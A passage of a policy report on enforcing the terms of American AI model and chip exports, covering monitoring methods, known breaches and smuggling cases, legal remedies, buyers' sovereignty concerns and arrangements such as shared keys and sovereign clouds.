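| Copy on the buyer's connected machines | Only what the buyer shares | Attestation, if the buyer allows it | Delay checks and visits | Forbidden users and uses |
| Copy on an isolated government network | Only what the government shares | Signed reports that the government carries out by hand | Visits, if the government allows them | Almost anything the government wants to hide |
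| Published weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone tracks the chips | Almost everything |

Isolating a ministry's network makes it harder for a thief to send the weights out, but it also rules out delay checks, live logs and Fleet Intelligence. The ministry might also refuse to send a chip to an American embassy, in case the chip still held traces of secret work. The exporter would then learn little after the sale, so it would have to decide beforehand whether it trusted the ministry.

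### Checks that reveal less

Some methods let the exporter check whether the terms are being kept without seeing the customer's data. In 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarise conversations, remove private details and group similar conversations together. Staff can look at the groups without reading the conversations. Because the tool hides groups below a minimum size, it is better at finding widespread misuse, such as a spam campaign run through many accounts, than at finding one official who is tracking a journalist.

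A developer could also put a misuse filter inside the protected area of a customer's server and use attestation to confirm that the filter was running. The server would report only the number of blocked requests, so the customer's secrets would stay on the premises. But the developer couldn't investigate those requests without asking the customer for more information.

Researchers have proposed similar checks for treaties between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that both sides would vet and that would sit outside the AI chips. Some would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the operator had declared. Others would measure how much electricity the chips use. A thousand chips that draw 700 watts each use 16,800 kilowatt-hours a day, so if the declared jobs account for only 12,000, something else has probably used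 the rest. Physically secured chips would rerun samples of the declared work to check that the operator had described it accurately.

The inspectors could receive only a pass or a fail, and the operator could add the devices to chips it already owned. But both sides would have to trust that the devices had no hidden way to leak data, and the operator could still hide work by running it at a site without them.

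## What has happened when the terms were broken?

In the publicly known cases, companies that hosted the service could cut off a customer within weeks of learning about the breach, while companies that had handed over a model or chips could do much less. Journalists uncovered several of the breaches, sometimes from documents the people involved had published or filed. American prosecutors took one to three years to bring charges over smuggled chips.

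### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud for such surveillance. According to the report, the unit had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls there since 2022, largely in the Netherlands. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had stored or processed data for it.

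Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring, after earlier press reports, and found no evidence of a breach. After the Guardian's report, it hired outside lawyers to look again. On 25 September, seven weeks after that report and about three years after the storage began, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

The investigators didn't read the unit's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They used Microsoft's own records, such as financial records and internal emails, and found evidence supporting parts of the report. A host can therefore investigate a customer without opening the customer's data, but Microsoft needed outsiders to tell it what to look for.

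The unit lost a supplier but probably kept the recordings. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta released its Llama 2 models for anyone to download in July 2023, under a policy that banned military use. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built by further training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers wanted the chatbot to gather and process intelligence, and trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues.

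Meta could not have noticed any of this because the model ran on other people's machines. Reuters reported it in November 2024, about five months after the researchers described the work.

Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. The second point was fair, because much better open models were available by then, including Chinese ones. But Meta could not have made a Chinese military academy delete its copy even if the model had been Meta's best.

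A few days later Meta changed its policy to exempt American defence agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use, not to keep the Chinese army out. It later extended the exemption to several allied countries.

### Servers for a company in Southeast Asia

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro in one of the largest cases over smuggled Nvidia chips. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers containing the chips, apparently as an ordinary customer. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that workers repackaged them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

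An American inspector came in December 2025, at least six months after those shipments. By then the men had allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of the dummy servers used to deceive inspectors. Surveillance cameras had recorded workers loosening labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer to move them to the dummies.

One of the men, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, nearly four years after that.

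The allegations against the other two men are unproven. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, had pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November, while a sales manager remained a fugitive. It also reported that the servers had gone to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denied receiving them. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro. The company said the alleged conduct broke its own rules, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*.

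### Smaller smuggling cases

Prosecutors have described similar methods in several smaller cases. The network in "Operation Gatekeeper" put a fake brand on Nvidia chips and declared them as generic computer parts, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). In that case too, a defendant allegedly helped stage sham inspections. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes another case, which involved a front company called Janford Realtor.

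In October 2026, an investigation of a California company by the FBI and other agencies led to the arrest of its owner, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). He had allegedly used false paperwork naming acceptable end users in Malaysia and Singapore, the kind of statement exporters rely on. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that the final buyers allegedly included the Chinese government.

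| Case | Goods | Scheme began | Charges made public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | At least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips | 2024 | December 2025 | A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty; prosecutors charged two other men |
| Janford Realtor | At least 50 H200s, several batches of H100s and ten supercomputers | 2023 | November 2025 | Prosecutors charged four people |
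| California server company | More than $300 million of servers | 2023 | October 2026 | Owner arrested |

Sentences can be far below the 20-year maximum. In June 2026 a federal court in California gave a Chinese national a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China, according to Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*.

The profits can be large enough that a year in prison may not deter everyone. The Financial Times found Chinese dealers selling racks of Nvidia chips in 2025 for about $489,000 each, roughly 50 percent above the American price, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. At that premium, 100 racks would sell for about $16 million more than they cost, before shipping and bribes.

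American policy has also changed while cases were under way. On the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. The earlier shipments were still crimes, because the smugglers had no licence.

### A rack in Shanghai

Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers with Nvidia chips, makes its customers promise in writing not to divert the servers. It also tells customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. In November 2026 Bloomberg found that one of Gigabyte's racks, containing 72 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, was in a Shanghai data centre.

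The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* explains how reporters found the rack through a loan. A Chinese company had offered the rack as collateral to a local bank, and the loan papers gave its serial number. The reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer and model. The bank had needed to know exactly which machine it was lending against, so the papers gave outsiders a record that the smugglers were unlikely to have provided.

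Gigabyte then traced the rack to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, about a year earlier. It said it didn't know how the rack had reached Shanghai and would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. It believed it had since sent the same customer further small shipments. No American or Taiwanese investigator had contacted Gigabyte by 30 November.

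Gigabyte told reporters that the shipment to Malaysia had an export licence, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026). This was presumably a Taiwanese licence, since American rules didn't generally require one for Malaysia at the time. The rack left Malaysia despite the licence and the customer's promise.

### Rented chips

Before November 2026, Chinese companies' use of rented chips often did not clearly breach any rule or agreement. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Blackwell chips bought by the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat had paid about $100 million for them after securing the Shanghai start-up INF Tech as a customer. Export lawyers told the newspaper the arrangement was legal, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. INF Tech said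 it complied with American rules and did no military research.

The 32 racks hold 72 chips each. At the B200's rating of 36,000 TPP per chip, they provide about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold in the November rule. Under BIS's reading of its older control, even the original deal might be illegal if INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing power.

In another 2025 case, four people flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a data centre there, which didn't break Malaysian law. Malaysia's trade ministry opened an inquiry, but apparently only into whether anyone had broken that law, according to Shilov in *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country*.

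The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. If that is roughly right, legal remote access supplied far more computing power than most of the smuggling cases in court.

### The Nvidia affair

The November 2026 rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of passing restricted chips to China. The scandal also concerns a relationship between Megaspeed's former chief, Alice Huang, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

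Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore arm of a Chinese gaming company and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia's processors by October 2025, when the New York Times reported suspicions about it, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites later reports of deals worth $12 billion.

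The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. A joint government statement on 16 November 2026 announced no charges.

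The case became a scandal that month, when the press reported the relationship and American officials' suspicion that Alice Huang had worked for Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump pressed for it, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. A day later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. That was 17 months after Nvidia itself decided to stop selling.

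Much of what politicians and newspapers have said about the affair is still unproven. Sources for the disputed points include WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, and Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

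| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restricted Nvidia chips reached China | Well supported by guilty pleas in other cases and by Chinese loan papers |
| Megaspeed diverted chips | Under investigation. The Commerce Department listed it over the risk of diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that it moved the hardware found in Shanghai |
| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Officials disagree about the evidence, and the Attorney General says investigators have reached no conclusion. China denies it |
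| Jensen Huang knew of diversion and lied about it | Senator Elizabeth Warren alleges this. Huang says he didn't believe Megaspeed was diverting chips |
| The Commerce Department acted too slowly | Senator Maria Cantwell alleges this. The department points to the investigation it opened in 2024 |

Huang answered questions from House committee leaders under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. One of them, Representative Gregory Meeks, said Huang accepted that some American AI chips had gone to China but didn't specifically say that they included Nvidia's. In a Senate statement two days later, quoted in Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that was diverting them.

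The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access four days after Huang's resignation. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* links the two events, while the department attributed the rule to the growth of cloud computing. Officials could hardly have written 132 pages in four days, so the scandal probably sped up a rule they were already preparing.

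Nvidia has since set up a board committee on national security and export control, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. An independent investigation for the board continues.

### Breaches that nobody has found

These cases can't show how often people break the terms, because unnoticed breaches leave no record. These became known because the ChatBIT researchers published a paper, the Shanghai company applied for a loan, and people who knew about Unit 8200's work talked to reporters. A ministry that misused its own copy of a model on an isolated network might not be exposed in any of these ways.

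There is also no well-documented public case of someone copying a model's weights at a foreign customer's site. Few developers have put their best models on other people's machines, so it may never have happened. It may also have happened without the developer noticing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

Smuggled hardware is easier to trace, but the court cases cover an unknown share of it. The government's joint statement reported 17 defendants in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth entered China in three months of 2025. Some of those chips may also be covered by the court cases, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't show how many the authorities missed.

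The known cases probably also make detection look faster than it is. A scheme that began in 2025 and takes four years to discover won't appear in any list until 2029, whereas one that investigators found in six months is already there.

### Closing accounts, withholding updates and withdrawing keys

A company that hosts a model can close an account without a court order, even if the customer is a foreign government with legal immunity. This is the quickest remedy, as the Microsoft case shows. But a customer can often switch to another supplier, and a customer that hides its identity can return under a new name, as happened with the fraudulent accounts used for distillation. A court in the customer's country might also order the exporter's local subsidiary to restore the service.

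If the operator has its own copy of the model, the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. It can withhold updates, which leaves the operator with an ageing model and perhaps with security flaws in the software that runs it. Losing updates matters to a bank that wants the best available assistant, but much less to an army that already has a tool good enough for its purpose.

Hardware makers can withhold support in the same way. Dell stopped all sales and support to Aperia, a Singapore company, in February 2025 over concerns about diversion, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*. Nvidia also refuses to repair restricted products. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing banned Nvidia chips, so buyers can get repairs elsewhere.

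An exporter can disable a copy of a model by withdrawing the decryption key if the operator holds the copy only in encrypted form. But a machine that fetches the key only when it restarts could keep running the model for months after the exporter withdraws the key. If the operator has already extracted the readable weights, they can keep using the model without the key.

None of these measures takes away what the customer has already gained. Unit 8200 could take its data elsewhere, and a company that has trained a model on rented chips keeps the model after the rental ends.

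### Suing

To get anything from a lawsuit, an exporter has to prove a breach, win the case and find property it can seize. An order to delete the model would be hard to enforce, because the operator could keep a hidden copy.

A developer that sues a foreign state faces two more problems. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, American courts generally can't hear cases against foreign governments, but the law has exceptions for commercial activity, arbitration agreements and governments that waive immunity. A health ministry that licensed a model would probably fall under one of these exceptions. The law also protects much government property from seizure, including military property, so the developer might win the case and still collect nothing.

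Meta would have had a particularly weak case over ChatBIT. It would have needed to show that an American court could hear a claim about military research in China, and then ask a Chinese court to act against the Chinese army.

Private companies don't have sovereign immunity, but their home courts may still refuse to help exporters. No general treaty obliges other countries to enforce American court judgments. Arbitration awards are usually easier to enforce, though a court may refuse one that conflicts with its country's public policy. A Chinese court might use this exception if an exporter claimed damages for a breach of American restrictions on China. China's 2021 law against foreign sanctions also lets Chinese companies sue businesses that carry out measures China considers discriminatory.

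The exporter may have more success if somebody involved in the breach has money in a friendly country. Gigabyte's Malaysian customer, for example, may have assets in Malaysia even if the rack is out of reach.

### Prosecuting

Unlike a company suing for breach of contract, prosecutors can threaten people with prison, but they need a defendant they can arrest. The fugitive in the Super Micro case may never appear in court. China has no extradition treaty with the United States, and countries that do have one usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries.

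Other countries can sometimes prosecute these cases under their own laws. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive in February 2025 on charges of defrauding server suppliers. The charges concern lies allegedly told to the suppliers, so they don't depend on American export law. The executive has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. Taiwan has also indicted nine people over the export of Nvidia B300 chips to China. A false end-user statement can therefore help prosecutors in another country, provided their government is willing to act.

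Charges against a foreign state are harder to pursue. The US Supreme Court decided in 2023 that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 doesn't protect a state-owned bank from criminal charges, but a state-owned company is easier to prosecute than a ministry or an army. US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and none has stood trial.

A long case may also do little to stop a large company. In November 2026 a jury in Brooklyn convicted the Chinese company Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets and bank fraud. It acquitted Huawei of racketeering and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The case first drew wide attention in 2018, when Huawei's chief financial officer was arrested. Frank (2026), in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, notes that Huawei has since become an important maker of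 AI chips, despite American restrictions. Huawei plans to appeal, and sentencing won't take place until September 2027, according to Morales (2026), in *Huawei convicted of money laundering, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and fraud*.

### Refusing licences and listing companies

The American government can refuse a company's next licence or put the company on the Entity List without going to court. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a majority vote by officials from several departments to add a company to the list, but a unanimous vote to remove it. This makes a listing hard to undo, which should worry a company that depends on American suppliers.

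BIS has also used listings against companies that delayed or evaded its end-use checks, so it doesn't always have to prove that goods are missing.

Neither remedy affects the chips and models a company already has. Refusing a licence also does little to restrict most AI models, which don't normally need one. An operator with enough chips for its work can wait out a ban or buy more through a front company. Receiving smuggled chips isn't a crime in China, so a buyer there faces little risk in its own courts.

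A seller's private refusal to supply a customer is even weaker. Nvidia stopped dealing with Megaspeed in June 2025, but other companies could still supply it until the November 2026 listing. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a unit of Gigabyte.

Foreign government agencies have no immunity from being listed, but political ties may protect friendly governments. If the UAE or Qatar broke its promises, American officials would have to weigh the breach against military cooperation and large investments in the United States. They might prefer to settle the matter privately, and outsiders might then never hear of it.

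## Who should hold the controls, the exporter or the buyer?

An exporter can enforce its terms only while it keeps some power over the system it has sold, and buyers have good reasons to fear that power. For a powerful unpublished model, the exporter should probably hold the key to the weights, and the buyer should hold the keys to its own data. The buyer should also have a weaker model that it can run on its own if the exporter cuts off access. This arrangement would still require each side to trust the other on some points.

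### What exporters want to keep

Many security analysts in Washington want American companies to run the systems they export. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* argues that an American cloud company can check its customers' identities, keep basic records of how they use the chips, and revoke access, while a company that sells the chips outright gives up "both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". IFP applies this argument mainly to countries that aren't close allies, and IFP would leave small exports almost unrestricted.

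The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* recommends that the government back large data centres only if their operators agree to keep Chinese customers out. It also suggests a way for operators to check what customers do without reading their data. Training a model moves far more data between server racks than running a finished one, so an operator could detect secret training by measuring that traffic.

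Exporters have commercial reasons for keeping control too. IFP favors cloud services partly because they bring in regular payments and encourage "long-term dependence on American infrastructure". A foreign government could decide not to buy because of that dependence.

### What buyers fear

Buyers most fear losing the service, and the June 2026 order on Anthropic's newest models showed how little warning they might get. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no details of the security concern and took effect the same day. Foreign customers lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

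Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cut-off "another wake-up call", according to Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, and he remembers foreign customers looking for alternatives to American technology then too. The June order was also badly timed, because it covered the last 18 days of applications for the first round of the exports programme. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out this conflict at the time.

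Buyers also worry about American courts and intelligence agencies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a provider to hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Frankfurt. Biometric Update's *From data residency to tech sovereignty* explains that the authorities need legal process and that the provider may have conflicting duties under European law. The Act doesn't require a company to break encryption if it has no key. But section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act can require "technical assistance". Computer Weekly's *Is cloud data sovereignty all just a case of 'Trust me, bro'?* suggests that this might include a software update that copies data out.

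Some governments have acted on these fears. Switzerland dropped plans to use Amazon's cloud for its national electronic identity system. The Netherlands blocked an American company, Kyndryl, from buying the Dutch firm that supports the country's login system for public services. Nobody had accused Kyndryl of misusing data, so the Dutch government was objecting to American ownership itself.

The Trump administration has answered by promising "AI sovereignty" built on American technology. Chavez (2026) objects in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* that Washington is offering this on its own terms while many countries are trying to depend less on the United States.

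### When the Pentagon was the buyer

The US government had a similar fear about Anthropic, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract and supplied its Claude models on classified networks. A dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons then led the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

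On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the 2018 procurement law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

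A foreign health ministry could make almost the same argument about any American supplier. The ruling only interprets an American law, and in August a federal court in California struck down a parallel designation made under a narrower law. That law requires sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and the court thought this didn't describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Still, American officials will find it harder to tell other governments that their fears are exaggerated.

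The appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon work but doesn't bar it from the whole federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In early December the designation was still in force and the request appeared to be pending.

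### A health ministry's model, one concession at a time

Suppose Chile's health ministry buys an American model to read scans and draft notes in public hospitals. The contract forbids police use. A year later, the interior ministry starts using the system to find people treated for injuries after a protest.

The developer can notice these searches and stop them if it hosts the model in the United States and its privacy promises allow it to look. But the health ministry has ordinary reasons to ask for more control. TechTarget's *Sovereign AI requires extending governance to AI layer* quotes an executive who lists five things a buyer should ask about: where the data is stored, where the model runs, where the weights are, who holds the encryption keys, and who operates the systems that manage users and route requests. The ministry could ask for control of these one at a time.

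| The ministry asks for | What it gains | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in Chile | Patient records stay under Chilean law | A site that Chilean police can't enter |
| Its own keys to the records and logs | An American court order to the developer yields only scrambled files | The ability to find the protest searches |
| Local staff to manage accounts | No foreign administrators | The power to check users or close one official's account |
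| The right to refuse updates | No hidden code or unwelcome changes | The power to repair a safeguard or add a misuse filter |
| Its own key to start the model | Hospitals keep working if Washington orders a cut-off | The power to suspend the service |
| A readable copy on an isolated network | It can run and alter the model alone | Any technical means of preventing copying or misuse |

After the second concession, the developer would probably learn of the protest searches only from a journalist or a whistleblower, but it could then suspend the service. After the fifth, it could know everything about the searches and still be able to do little except withhold updates or sue.

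The ministry doesn't need the fifth concession to protect patients' privacy, because it can hold the keys to their records while the developer keeps the key to the weights. The ministry wants the key to the weights because it fears being cut off, and other measures can partly address that risk.

One option is for the server to request a new 30-day permission from the developer every day. If the developer stopped answering, the hospitals would still have at least 29 days to find another system. This would work even if the American government had ordered the cut-off, provided the developer couldn't cancel permissions it had already given. But the interior ministry could also keep searching during that time. A contract that promises a notice period gives less protection, because a government order can override it.

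The ministry could also keep an open-weight model on its own machines. It might read scans less well, but an emergency department could probably manage with it for a few months.

### Sovereign clouds

American cloud companies now sell versions of some of these concessions as "sovereign cloud" services, which keep data, staff or legal control in the customer's country or region. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* describes a service in which staff living in Europe approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft's engineers, which is recorded in a tamper-evident log. Customers can keep their encryption keys on their own devices.

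Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. EU citizens run it through companies registered in Germany, and they have a copy of the source code needed to maintain it, according to SoylentNews. The copy should help the service survive a break with its American parent for at least a while. But Amazon still owns those companies, and without updates from Seattle the software would gradually become outdated.

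Customers of these services must still trust the provider while its computers process their data, though confidential computing reduces the need for that trust. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that at least two American providers offer confidential computing in data centres in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa. It costs more than ordinary cloud computing, so CNAS suggests that the exports programme cover part of the difference for health, finance and defence.

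IFP also recommends combining confidential computing with data centres in the buyer's country. This keeps the buyer's data private while the American company still controls the machines. It is good protection against spying, but the company can still cut off the buyer's access.

Local ownership helps more with foreign law. In France, Orange and Capgemini own a company called Bleu that will run Microsoft's software for public bodies. An American court can't simply order Bleu to hand over files as it could order Microsoft. But Bleu presumably still needs Microsoft's updates, so its customers have to trust Microsoft to keep supplying them and not to tamper with them.

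A buyer can also disconnect completely. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could run large AI models on their own hardware with no connection to its cloud, while Microsoft provided support and updates. This addresses most of the buyer's fears, but only if a developer is willing to put its model on the customer's hardware, and the developer would have to trust the customer almost entirely to do that.

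Too much local control can also make a service less reliable. CNAS gives the example of Iranian strikes that took down two of Amazon's three data centres in the UAE and disrupted banks and payments. Amazon could normally have moved the work to another country, but the UAE's rules on keeping data at home limited this. Chile's hospitals might be safer with an encrypted backup in Brazil than with everything in Santiago.

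### Shared keys, data embassies and joint oversight

The developer and the health ministry could share the key to the weights. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1979. The key is a number *k*, and a computer picks another number *a* at random and gives each holder one point on the line

*y* = *k* + *ax*.

If *k* is 7 and *a* is 5, the developer gets the point (1, 12), the ministry gets (2, 17) and a neutral third party gets (3, 22). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find that it crosses the axis at 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock.)

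The ministry and the third party could then restart the model if the US government ordered the developer to refuse. But they could also combine their points on an ordinary laptop to recover the key, decrypt the weights and keep a copy. To prevent this, each point would have to be stored in a tamper-resistant device that releases it only to approved hardware. Both sides would also have to agree on a third party that neither government could pressure, which may be harder than splitting the key.

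A "data embassy" limits the host country's legal power over servers on its territory. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter Estonia's part without permission. Chile could grant an American developer a protected room for its model, so that a local judge couldn't order the weights seized. The developer would have to trust Chile to honour the agreement in a crisis. The hospitals would still have reason to fear a cut-off, because the room would strengthen the developer's control.

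Joint oversight bodies let both sides see how the system is run. Amazon employees hold three of the five seats on the advisory board of the company's European cloud, and independent members hold the other two. Britain had stronger oversight of Huawei. From 2014, a board led by a British official oversaw a centre that inspected the company's telecoms equipment and source code. The board severely criticised Huawei's engineering, and by 2018 it could give only limited assurance about the risks. Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks in 2020, after new American sanctions on the company. Inspection gave British officials much better information but didn't make them willing to depend on Huawei.

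For AI, IFP proposes giving buyers a kit that lets them test a model on their own premises without seeing its weights. Chile could use one to check how well the model reads scans and whether the developer has swapped in a different version. Chile would still have to trust the developer not to withdraw the model.

### Would strict terms send buyers to China?

Exporters' terms matter less if the buyer can get a similar model without them. CNAS warns that American companies could lose customers to Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper and which buyers can adapt and run themselves. When the June order took effect, investors similarly warned that it would help Chinese rivals catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

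Many governments favor open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language model projects that disclose how they work, 19 build on an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both. American companies also favor open weights. Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter arguing that they give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on".

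There is less evidence that American security terms drive buyers to China. The America First Policy Institute says that over 40 percent of smartphone users in Africa now use Chinese AI models by default, because the phone maker Transsion installed them. But Transsion is a Chinese company, so it might well have chosen Chinese models whatever the American terms were. The figure also seems to count every owner of a Transsion phone as a user of the new AI assistant.

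Chinese companies also sell "all-in-one" boxes that combine chips, software and open models. IFP found one from Huawei and iFlytek advertised for nearly 70 foreign countries, but most such boxes go to customers in China. Chinese factories made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, compared with about 11 million from American companies. A country that rejects American terms therefore can't easily buy a large Chinese data centre instead.

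This gives the United States more room to insist on strict terms for chips than for models. If Chile can download a Chinese model that reads scans nearly as well, strict terms on the American one protect little and may lose the sale. Strict terms protect much more when the American model has a dangerous capability that no open model has. Weak terms could then give a hostile government that capability, and winning a customer from China wouldn't make up for it.

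Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a similar middle position on chips after the Diffusion Rule collapsed. It warned that too much control would cut American companies off from major markets, but still favoured different terms for different groups of countries, with better terms for partners such as India and Poland.

Chinese models create a different kind of dependence. Lawfare compares them with the subsidised equipment that helped Chinese telecoms companies enter poorer countries, because a free model can lead a buyer to pay for the systems around it. The Chinese government may also restrict the supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding advanced AI models to its export control catalogue. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion weights or rank among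 the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule.

The draft would not restrict online access and would exempt open-source technology that is already public. The consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A hospital that has already downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it, but it may not be able to get the next one.

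### What the exports programme is for

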